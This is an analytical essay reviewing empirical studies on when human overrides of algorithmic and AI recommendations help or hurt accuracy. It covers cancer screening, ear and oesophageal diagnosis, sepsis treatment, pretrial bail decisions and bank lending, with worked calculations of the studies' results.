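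People dismiss each other's correct suspicions as well. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022), Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues studied 487,118 women in Norway, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Of the 911 interval cancers, 12.8% were in women flagged by at least one radiologist but cleared in a later discussion. Women who were flagged and then cleared had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged.

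After arbitration, the AI arm found slightly more cancers than the human arm and made slightly fewer false recalls. The gain in cancers found could be due to chance, but the AI arm was clearly no worse by the study's margin of five percentage points. It needed 53% more arbitrations but about 40% less reading time overall, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Without the arbitrators' overrides, the AI arm would have recalled more than three times as many healthy women.

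### Ear disease and Barrett's oesophagus

In two other studies, the AI was usually right, and clinicians would have been more accurate had they always followed it. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. For the main diagnosis, they chose between chronic ear infection, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same photographs while able to see the AI's answers. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, but the AI alone scored 95%.

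A clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. The clinicians then accepted the AI's answer 395 times and rejected it 104 times. Only 33 of the 104 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. The study's totals imply that the AI was right in at least 64 of the other 71 rejections, so the rejections introduced about twice as many errors as they corrected.

In another 33 readings, the clinician first gave the same correct diagnosis as the AI and then, with the AI's answer on the screen, gave a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the normal variation in one person's readings over time and don't count these cases as rejections. They are still overrides, and all 33 were harmful. The clinicians took a median of three seconds per image, although they were allowed a minute.

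Professors' rejections of the AI's answer were correct 42% of the time, compared with 47% for senior residents and 17% for junior residents. The professors were much more accurate than the senior residents without AI (79% against 65%) but less accurate with it (90% against 94%). When the professors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they rejected its answer 34% of the time, about twice as often as the senior residents. The sample included only three professors and 100 images, so this is weak evidence about professors in general.

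Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two experienced ear specialists had agreed, and did not record how many they discarded. The discarded images were probably the hardest ones, where the AI would have made more errors and a clinician would have had more chances to correct it. The AI is therefore likely to be less accurate in everyday practice than the 95% reported, and the study can't show whether overrides help in doubtful cases. The clinicians also had no patient to question or examine, so they had no information beyond what the AI had to justify an override.

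Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists assess videos of it for cancer or precancerous changes, with and without AI. Specialists had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue samples, which is a more reliable reference standard than agreement between two people looking at a photograph.

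The researchers' breakdown covers 1,034 diagnoses that endoscopists made with AI help. The AI was right in 880 of them and the endoscopists in 770. The endoscopists were wrong in 165 cases where the AI was right, 16% of the total, and right in 55 cases where it was wrong. In 154 of the 165, they had been wrong before they saw the AI's output and stayed wrong. In the other 11, they abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported.

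The four experts were no better than the other 18 participants at judging when to override the AI. Both groups misdiagnosed about 19% of the cases the AI got right. Of the cases the AI got wrong, the experts diagnosed 33% correctly and the others 37%. Roser and colleagues don't separate missed cancers from false alarms in this breakdown, so the overrides may look better or worse once errors are weighted by severity.

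The next table applies the break-even rule to these studies, counting all errors as equally serious. Overrides improve accuracy if the first ratio is larger than the second. For the ear study, the table gives the smallest numbers of repaired and introduced errors that fit the published totals.

| | Wrong outputs that clinicians corrected | Right outputs that clinicians replaced | Ratio of the two rates | Ratio needed to break even |
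|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts in Seoul (Park and colleagues) | 340 of 354 (96%) | 15 of 28 (54%) | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| AI recalls in breast screening (Warren and colleagues) | 2,307 of 3,124 (74%) | 93 of about 437 (21%) | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Barrett's oesophagus (Roser and colleagues) | 55 of 154 (36%) | 165 of 880 (19%) | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Ear disease (Yi and colleagues) | 33 of 65 (51%) | 97 of 1,235 (8%) | 6.5 | 19 |

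The doctors in Seoul and the endoscopists were about equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but the doctors' overrides helped because almost all the alerts were wrong, while the endoscopists' overrides did harm because most of the AI's answers were right. The clinicians in the ear study were the best at this, but they still lost accuracy because the AI made so few errors for them to correct.

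The alerts and the breast-screening recalls both warned of something rare. Even a good detector of a rare problem produces mostly false alarms, so people who dismiss its warnings will usually be right. The few warnings they wrongly dismiss may matter far more than the false alarms, but this table gives those mistakes no extra weight.

### Radiologists and the AI's confidence

In the radiology experiments by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, described earlier, seeing the AI's predictions did not change radiologists' accuracy on average, because gains on some X-rays offset losses on others. Moehring explains in an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), that radiologists became more accurate when the AI's prediction was confident, especially when it confidently predicted that a patient did not have the condition. When the prediction was uncertain, they did worse than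 radiologists who saw no prediction.

If a radiologist is fairly sure that an X-ray shows pneumonia but the AI gives a 50% probability, treating that prediction as separate evidence, as these radiologists did, may move the radiologist from a correct reading towards the AI's uncertain one. A radiologist can therefore give too little weight to the AI's confident predictions and still be misled by its uncertain ones.

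### Doctors with a language model

A chatbot may give a doctor several diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and next steps, and the doctor can use some parts and ignore others. Because there is often no single answer to accept or reject, researchers tend to score the doctor's whole answer and compare it with the model's.

In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who had access to a chatbot did no better at diagnostic reasoning than those who did not, although the chatbot alone did better than the physicians (summarised in Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*).

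In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the joint performance of doctors and AI by changing how they worked together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to assess each case itself, compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. In a randomised trial, 70 doctors worked on up to six written cases based on real patients. Other doctors, who did not know which answers came from the AI, graded the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

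Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources such as medical databases and web searches, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the model, and 85% when they used the model from the start. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 90%), but this comparison used only 30 of the model's answers, and its lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that the model's help improved the doctors' answers, but not whether the doctors made the model's answers better or worse.

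The doctors who answered first could also revise their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and most of the rest stayed the same. But the model's second opinion may not have been fully independent. The researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, and the transcripts suggest that it did not always do so. If the model repeated a doctor's mistake, its opinion would have given the doctor no reason to reconsider.

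Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of AI-assisted medical decisions and found no consistent advantage for experts. AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, so most of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations in which a mistake could not hurt a patient.

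### Sepsis treatment

Clinicians' own decisions can also be much better than the advice they receive. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with drugs called vasopressors. The right amounts are often unclear, particularly in patients with several illnesses.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI model on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated that following its recommendations would have led to better results overall than the treatments the patients received. But this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal signs in several organs.

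The researchers then wrote up six complex cases and gave them to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Some physicians saw the one treatment the AI recommended, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI.

Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose exactly what it recommended in only about 27% of decisions. They chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation, so their overrides helped a great deal.

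Physicians still took the AI's advice into account. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid by amount of fluid and amount of vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians with AI chose a treatment one step away from it more often than physicians without AI (39% against 26%, though this difference could be due to chance). These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. When the recommendation was good, physicians with AI chose a neighbouring treatment less often than those without it. A few said the advice had made them look at the case again, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me".

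The other formats were less useful. Physicians shown options to consider chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those shown options to avoid. Some in the first group found conflicting suggestions frustrating, and many in the second wanted to know what to do rather than what not to do.

The experiment supports overriding weak advice more strongly than it supports providing it. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without AI and 56.3% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A panel's opinion, rather than patient outcomes, determined which treatments counted as optimal. Because the researchers chose cases where the model was likely to perform poorly, the results don't show how these physicians would have responded to its advice in routine cases. If they had overridden it just as often in those cases, they might have replaced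 many good recommendations with worse ones.

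## Overrides of bail recommendations

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. The judge can release the person outright, impose conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money as security (bail), or order detention. Many courts give the judge a risk score and a recommendation, which the judge may override. The score estimates the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends (pretrial misconduct).

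Most of these tools are simple formulas that add up points for things like age and past convictions, and they predict only moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites results for six pretrial tools. The tools scored a defendant who went on to misbehave higher than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Judges therefore have plenty of errors to correct, if they can recognise them.

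### Selective labels

Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which cases get an outcome, or "label".

A judge's mistakes are visible only when they are mistakes of leniency. If the judge releases someone the tool recommended detaining, a new arrest will show that the override failed. But if the judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing, nothing can show that the person would have behaved well.

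Researchers can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. Suppose two people have the same score and the judge jails the one who has threatened a witness. The released person's good behaviour is weak evidence of what the jailed one would have done.

### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

Judges also differ in how many people they are willing to release. A strict judge can achieve a low misconduct rate without special skill by jailing everyone who seems at all risky. In this invented example, the algorithm releases defendants in order of risk score, lowest first, until it has released the same share as the judge.

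| | Release rate | Misconduct among people the judge released | Algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 16% | 17% | −1 point |
| Judge B | 75% | 14% | 12% | +2 points |

Judge B's defendants misbehave less often than Judge A's, but only because she jails a quarter of them. The algorithm would have done better while jailing the same number of defendants. Judge A does better than the algorithm, even though his defendants misbehave more often.

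*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the effect of a judge's overrides as *M* − *A*, where *M* is the misconduct rate among the people the judge releases and *A* is the algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate. A positive figure means that the judge did worse than the algorithm.

A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but wants a release rate ten percentage points higher will override many recommendations and still score zero, because the measure reflects only disagreement about which people to jail, not how many. It covers needless detention as well as misconduct. With the number of releases fixed, a judge who jails one more person who would have misbehaved must release one more who would not, so misconduct and needless detention fall together.

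### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the country to use a pretrial risk tool. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime. It recommended detention only for people with the highest new-crime score, about 16% of cases.

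Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the people the tool would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released. Because the tool recommended release far more often, more than half of the overrides were detentions, and researchers can't observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. Without assumptions about that behavior, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

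To narrow that range, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that judges work in rotating shifts. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random, so over many cases each judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would approximate the rate for the whole population when free, including the people other judges jail. None of the 62 judges did, but some came close, so one can estimate that rate by extending the trend across judges.

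Suppose four judges release 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of their defendants, and the misconduct rates among those they release are 14%, 15%, 16% and 17%. Misconduct rises by one point for every five-point increase in the release rate. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% for all defendants.

The estimate also shows how well the judges choose whom to jail. Out of 1,000 defendants, the strictest judge releases 800, of whom 112 misbehave. If all 1,000 were free, 180 would misbehave, so the 200 in jail would account for the other 68. Their misconduct rate would be 34%, compared with 14% for the people released, so the judge in this example is good at picking out risky defendants.

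In the real data, the line was almost flat. Defendants released by more lenient judges did not have higher misconduct rates, and the estimated rate for all defendants was 14.7%. The researchers then repeated the calculation for only the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, about 84.5% of the total. This gave 13.8%, the misconduct rate if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who released the same share of defendants, 16% of whom then committed misconduct, would therefore be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. To compare judges with other release rates, the researchers moved the algorithm's risk cut-off up or down.

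### How the judges did

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been had the algorithm chosen whom to release at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm would have prevented about 300 pretrial offences a year without jailing more people. They also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

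These shares account for luck, which matters because some judges heard few cases. The data are too noisy to reliably identify which judges belong to the 10%, but the differences between judges persisted. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

At the tool's own cut-off, the misconduct rate under the algorithm was 13.8%, less than one point below the 14.7% expected from random release. More than half of the 2.4-point gap between the algorithm and the judges therefore comes from the judges doing worse than random release, and the size of that part depends heavily on the 14.7% estimate.

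That estimate implies, surprisingly, that jailed defendants would have misbehaved just 9% of the time if released, even though those whom judges jailed against the tool's advice tended to have longer criminal records. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved, so the rate among all defendants could be as low as 14.7% only if the rate among jailed defendants was about 9%. The margin of error on the 14.7% allows a rate among jailed defendants of anywhere from zero to about 20%. At the upper end, the judges would have been choosing better than chance overall. The standard error on the "nearly 70%" is also large, at 14 points.

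The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is better supported. It depends more on the people for whom the tool recommended release, and judges released 88% of them, so the researchers had fewer missing outcomes to estimate. When they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about the algorithm's results beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

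(Since 14.7% is lower than 15.9%, Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would reduce the misconduct *rate*. The number of people who misbehave would still rise, from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would be free.)

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) also compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate. It found that the algorithm could substantially outperform judges working alone, but it simulated the algorithm's decisions and did not study judges who had seen its advice. Angelova and colleagues built the same type of algorithm, which combines many small decision trees, and tested it on their city's cases. Its misconduct rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower than that of the city's simple points system, and 95% of judges did worse than it, up from 90% with the points system. Switching to the new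 algorithm would therefore have made much less difference than using the points system better.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for people with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict who was better. The only background that did was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That group loosely included every judge with more than a 10% chance of outperforming the algorithm, so the differences between the groups probably appear smaller than they are.

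Both groups treated the tool's inputs in nearly the same way, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that the difference lay in private information. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of under five minutes. The report included details that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, a fuller account of the charge and a court officer's concerns.

The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these factors did little to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as an officer's warning that the person was a threat to others, even though these did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better judges said they gave less weight to race when setting money bail, and more to mental health, drug use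 and what the defendant could afford.

The weaker judges also became less likely to release defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A different judge had usually released the person arrested, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Among all judges, the extra detentions did not noticeably reduce misconduct.

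The better judges also set different conditions of release. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to require money and 13 points more likely to order supervision, and they ordered drug or alcohol conditions more often. If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, these judges may have outperformed the algorithm partly by helping people after release, not only by predicting misconduct better. The method can't separate these explanations because it treats each person's chance of misconduct as fixed.

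### What else the result depends on

The comparison is fair only if the judges were trying to prevent the misconduct the researchers measured. The law in this city lets bail judges consider a defendant's characteristics only as far as they bear on misconduct, so these judges have less room than most decision-makers to claim another aim. They might still worry more about violence than about missed court dates, but when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. Scoring judges only on missed court dates, or only on new arrests, gave similar results.

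Leniency toward particular groups doesn't seem to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers repeated the analysis by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to have smaller racial gaps in release.

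### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Wisconsin seems to show the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that a risk tool alone made worse bail decisions than a human judge. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores people on their age and nine facts about their criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases the person without a deposit.

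Only one judge took part. The paper sometimes uses the plural "judges", but it also says that the same judge decided the cases in both halves of the trial, and Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) confirms that a single judge held all the hearings, between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and the paper describes the data as interim, with about 40% of the cases enrolled.

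The judge saw the tool's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The researchers could also work out what the tool recommended in the other half. A longer version of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gives the case counts.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
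| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |

The judge overrode the tool's recommendation in 24% of the cases where it was shown, and about 70% of those overrides were lenient. When the recommendation was hidden, the judge's decision differed from it in 30% of cases. The Harvard Gazette reports that 30% as the share of recommendations the judge rejected, but the judge hadn't seen the recommendations in those cases.

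Showing the recommendation brought the judge's decisions closer to the tool's without making them measurably more accurate. The researchers could establish this despite selective labels because the cases were randomly split in half, with the recommendation shown in only one half. About the same share of people in each half would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If fewer of those people get signature bonds when the judge sees the recommendation, more of them must be getting needless cash bail. For example, if the share of all arrestees who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble falls from 60% to 58%, needless cash bail has risen by two percentage points, whatever its level was before.

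### Bounds on the tool's errors

Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because the tool never decided a case. When the two agree, they make the same errors. When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge set a signature bond, the outcome shows which was right. But when the judge set cash bail against the tool's recommendation, the data don't show how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the tool's decisions could have produced.

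In the hidden-recommendation half, for example, the judge gave 195 people a signature bond against the tool's recommendation. If police rearrested a quarter of them, which is the rate for new crime in the whole sample, the tool would have been right about 49 of them and wrong about 146. Nobody knows what the 89 people in the last row would have done, so the table shows the two extremes.

| Tool's errors compared with the judge's | If all 89 would have stayed out of trouble | If police would have rearrested all 89 |
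|---|---|---|
| Needless cash bail | 57 more | 146 more |
| Signature bonds followed by a new crime | 49 fewer | 40 more |
| All errors | 8 more | 186 more |

The tool causes more needless cash bail even in its best case. Whether it prevents more crime depends entirely on the missing outcomes. The total is also sensitive to small changes in the rearrest rate. If police had rearrested 30% of the 195 people instead of 25%, the tool would have made 11 fewer errors than the judge in its best case.

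The published bounds draw on both halves of the trial, so they are tighter, but they have the same pattern. The tool clearly set needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The two did not clearly differ in how often they failed to prevent new crime. Their overall error rates for new crime did not clearly differ either, except among non-white arrestees, for whom the tool's rate was worse. For new crime, the judge was clearly preferable only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Below these thresholds, it was unclear from the data which was better, and the tool was never clearly preferable.

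The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an older open-weight language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too would have imposed far more needless cash bail than the judge did.

Neither result shows that the judge's overrides were good. When the researchers split the cases by what the tool recommended, showing the judge the recommendation did not clearly improve decisions in either group. They also looked for types of cases in which the judge should follow the tool, and found them only among people with high scores and a warning of violence, where the possible gain was still tiny.

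### Why the two studies disagree

The tool and the judge differed most in their threshold for cash bail. In Dane County, the tool recommended it in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Even if the tool had ranked people exactly as the judge did, imposing cash bail that much more often would have led to more needless cash bail. James Greiner, a co-author of the trial, told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to be "set to be too harsh", and he and his colleague Kosuke Imai suggested recalibrating it.

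In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended detention in 16% of cases and the judges detained 17% of defendants, so its threshold was already close to the judges' average. Angelova and colleagues removed any remaining difference by matching release rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood. That test suits a court considering adopting the tool unchanged, but it doesn't measure whether the judge or the tool is better at telling risky people from safe ones. Measuring that would require raising the tool's threshold until it set cash bail in 25% of cases and comparing again, and the published results do not include this test.

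A harsher tool should have missed fewer crimes. The trial found no clear sign that it did, which hints that harshness may not be the whole explanation, but the bounds on missed crimes are too wide to conclude much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that choosing a threshold is a value judgement, since a court more worried about crime than about needless detention might have wanted the harsher setting.

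The choice of outcome probably matters less, but it may have made the Dane County tool look worse. The tool's recommendation combines the risks of missed court dates, new crime and violent crime, but the researchers scored it on one at a time. If the tool recommends cash bail for someone because they often miss court, that will look like a false alarm when the outcome is violent crime. Only 5% of the cases led to violent crime, so almost any tool that recommended cash bail for 36% of arrestees would have done badly by that measure. In the mid-Atlantic study, changing the outcome made little difference.

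The settings differ too. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city chose between detention and release, while the choice in Dane County was between cash bail and a signature bond, and some people who get cash bail pay it and go free. The mid-Atlantic city had also developed its tool on its own defendants. Most important, the Dane County trial had only one judge. If a tenth of judges can beat a well-set algorithm, this may have been one of them, and the trial can't show how common such judges are.

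So the trial is good evidence against that tool at that threshold, but weak evidence that judges in general are better than algorithms at choosing whom to release. The mid-Atlantic study covers far more judges and compares their skill with the algorithm's more fairly, but it relies on stronger assumptions about the people who stayed in jail.

### Recommendations and blame

Judges may override a recommendation less often when it protects them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky reform that separated the recommendation from the prediction. Judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new policy also recommended against requiring money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change.

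Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to those for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Part of this increase came from the reform also requiring judges to consider risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusted the results for the rest. For defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

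If judges had cared only about predicting misconduct, a recommendation that added no new prediction should not have changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that when a judge releases someone on the tool's advice and that person commits a crime, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the policy, so the mistake hurts the judge less. The results fit this explanation, though they don't measure blame directly.

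Elections seem to have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. A fall in a court's override rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its judges have become better at judging the tool's advice.

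### Sentencing and officers' overrides

Overrides are harder to evaluate at sentencing than at bail. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges use risk scores in sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Angelova and colleagues cite their work to show why the bail method doesn't work for sentencing, where a judge may legally pursue several aims and the algorithm usually predicts only some of them. If a tool rates a 19-year-old as high risk and the judge gives a short sentence because the offender is young, a later crime doesn't prove that the judge misjudged the risk. The judge may have expected it and still thought a longer sentence unjust. Albright lists the same work among studies suggesting that decision-makers respond differently to algorithms depending on a person's age or social position.

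Court staff also override risk scores. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial services officers could recommend departing from the algorithm in certain situations, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The aggravating factors they recorded helped predict misconduct, so their reports contained useful information that the score left out. This doesn't show that their overrides were better than the algorithm, because an officer with useful information can still recommend detention too often. When the judge agreed and jailed the defendant, no one could observe whether the defendant would have committed misconduct if released, so the officer's recommendation couldn't be checked either.

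## Overrides of credit decisions

When someone applies for a loan, a scoring model estimates how likely they are to repay, and the lender normally approves applicants who score above a cut-off. A loan officer can override the model by approving an applicant who scored below the cut-off (a low-side override) or rejecting one who scored above it (a high-side override). The officer can also follow the model in approving a loan but change its size, interest rate or length.

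An override produces a repayment record only when an officer lends to someone the model rejected. If the officer turns away someone the model approved, there is no loan to repay, so the lender can't tell whether it avoided a loss or lost a good customer. Rejected applicants pose the same selective labels problem as jailed defendants.

A low-side override helps if the loan earns more than the lender would have made by refusing it, even if it performs worse than other loans. Suppose a lender gains 1,000 from a loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on one that isn't, so it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. If 95% of ordinary borrowers repay but only 85% of those approved by override do, the override loans still earn an average of 250 each.

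### Approvals against the system's advice

*Gender and Credit Risk* (Reynal-Querol and Montalvo, 2020) studied about 380,000 applications for mortgages and personal loans at Spanish banks in the years around the 2008 financial crisis. Loan officers saw a risk score and a recommendation based on their bank's lending policies. The rules allowed them to approve a loan against the recommendation only in exceptional cases, but between 2002 and 2008 they approved around 80% of the loans the system recommended rejecting. Their most common reason was that the applicant might bring the bank more business. Some of the applicants they approved were on a list of known defaulters.

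Among loans with the same risk score, those approved against the recommendation were more likely to become delinquent, meaning the borrower fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. Spanish banks hardly varied their interest rates with risk, so these borrowers didn't pay extra to cover the higher risk.

Male and female officers handled very similar applications, but before 2009 the men approved 81% of those the system recommended rejecting, while the women approved 65%. The men's loans in this group had a delinquency rate 4.1 percentage points higher than the women's. If the men approved the same kinds of applicants as the women plus another 16 in every 100, the extra loans must have had a delinquency rate roughly 20 points above the women's average. This estimate is rough because the men's loans also did one point worse when the system had recommended approval.

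After 2008, the bank banned approvals that went against the recommendation, and the difference in delinquency between men's and women's loans disappeared. The bank was also making far fewer loans by then, so a small difference would have been harder to detect.

German savings banks had better results. *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) examined more than a million loan applications and found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. Applicants who fail a sound scoring rule should repay less often on average. If those approved by officers repaid as well as other borrowers, either the officers picked the better applicants or the rule was too strict. The Spanish officers approved four fifths of the applicants they were supposed to reject, so they can't have been very selective.

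### Soft information and the slider experiment

The German officers used discretion most for existing customers and people of medium credit quality. For customers with no credit history, they relied mainly on soft information, which is hard to verify or record as data, such as how well a borrower explains a bad year. Income, debts and past payments are hard information, which a model can use directly. Soft information is the main kind of private information in lending.

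*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders do better when they can add such knowledge to a model's recommendation. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, an arrangement called trade credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit line. The average lender had over 7,000 borrowers, so few lenders could study each one closely.

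At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider for raising or lowering each credit line. The slider started at the model's recommendation, and lenders were told to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other lenders could still depart from the recommendation, but their companies limited how far, so the experiment compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, not with the model alone.

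Over the next three months, lenders with the slider did better on average, as measured by their customers' later payments and credit scores. Credit risk improved only for very opaque borrowers, private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For public companies and for private firms with social media accounts, lenders with and without the slider did about equally well. Credit2B already collected unconventional data, which may have left the lenders little to add about these firms.

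Where lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider did worse on credit risk, but their sales orders grew more. A supplier might knowingly offer a risky customer a larger credit line to keep a rival from winning the account. That override is harmful as measured by late payments, but it could still raise profit if the extra sales earn more than the late payments cost. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so its predictions couldn't account for the extra sales.

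### A small-business lender in China

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company in Zhejiang province that had let an AI model make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought back loan officers, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover likely losses. The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve each application and on what terms. A randomly assigned officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

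The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them, but it suggested terms for those too. On average, the officers lent more than the AI suggested, for longer and at lower rates.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
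| Profit | CNY 12,109 (calculated) | CNY 13,153 |

Chen and colleagues calculate the officers' profit by discounting what borrowers actually paid to its value on the day of the loan and subtracting the amount lent. Nobody borrowed on the AI's terms, so the researchers had to estimate its profit. They assume that a borrower offered a smaller limit would have drawn proportionally less and been just as likely to default.

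In one example, the AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew CNY 100,000, and the company made CNY 5,933. The AI's limit was half the officer's, so the calculation assumes that the borrower would have drawn only CNY 50,000 on the AI's terms, for a profit of CNY 3,491. It therefore attributes the extra CNY 2,442 to the officer's decision.

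But the AI's limit would also have allowed the borrower to draw the full CNY 100,000. If the borrower had done so, the AI's higher interest rate would have earned the company about CNY 6,982, so the officer's decision would have cost it about CNY 1,049. Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their limit, because those with larger limits drew more. However, some officers may have set larger limits for people who already wanted to borrow more.

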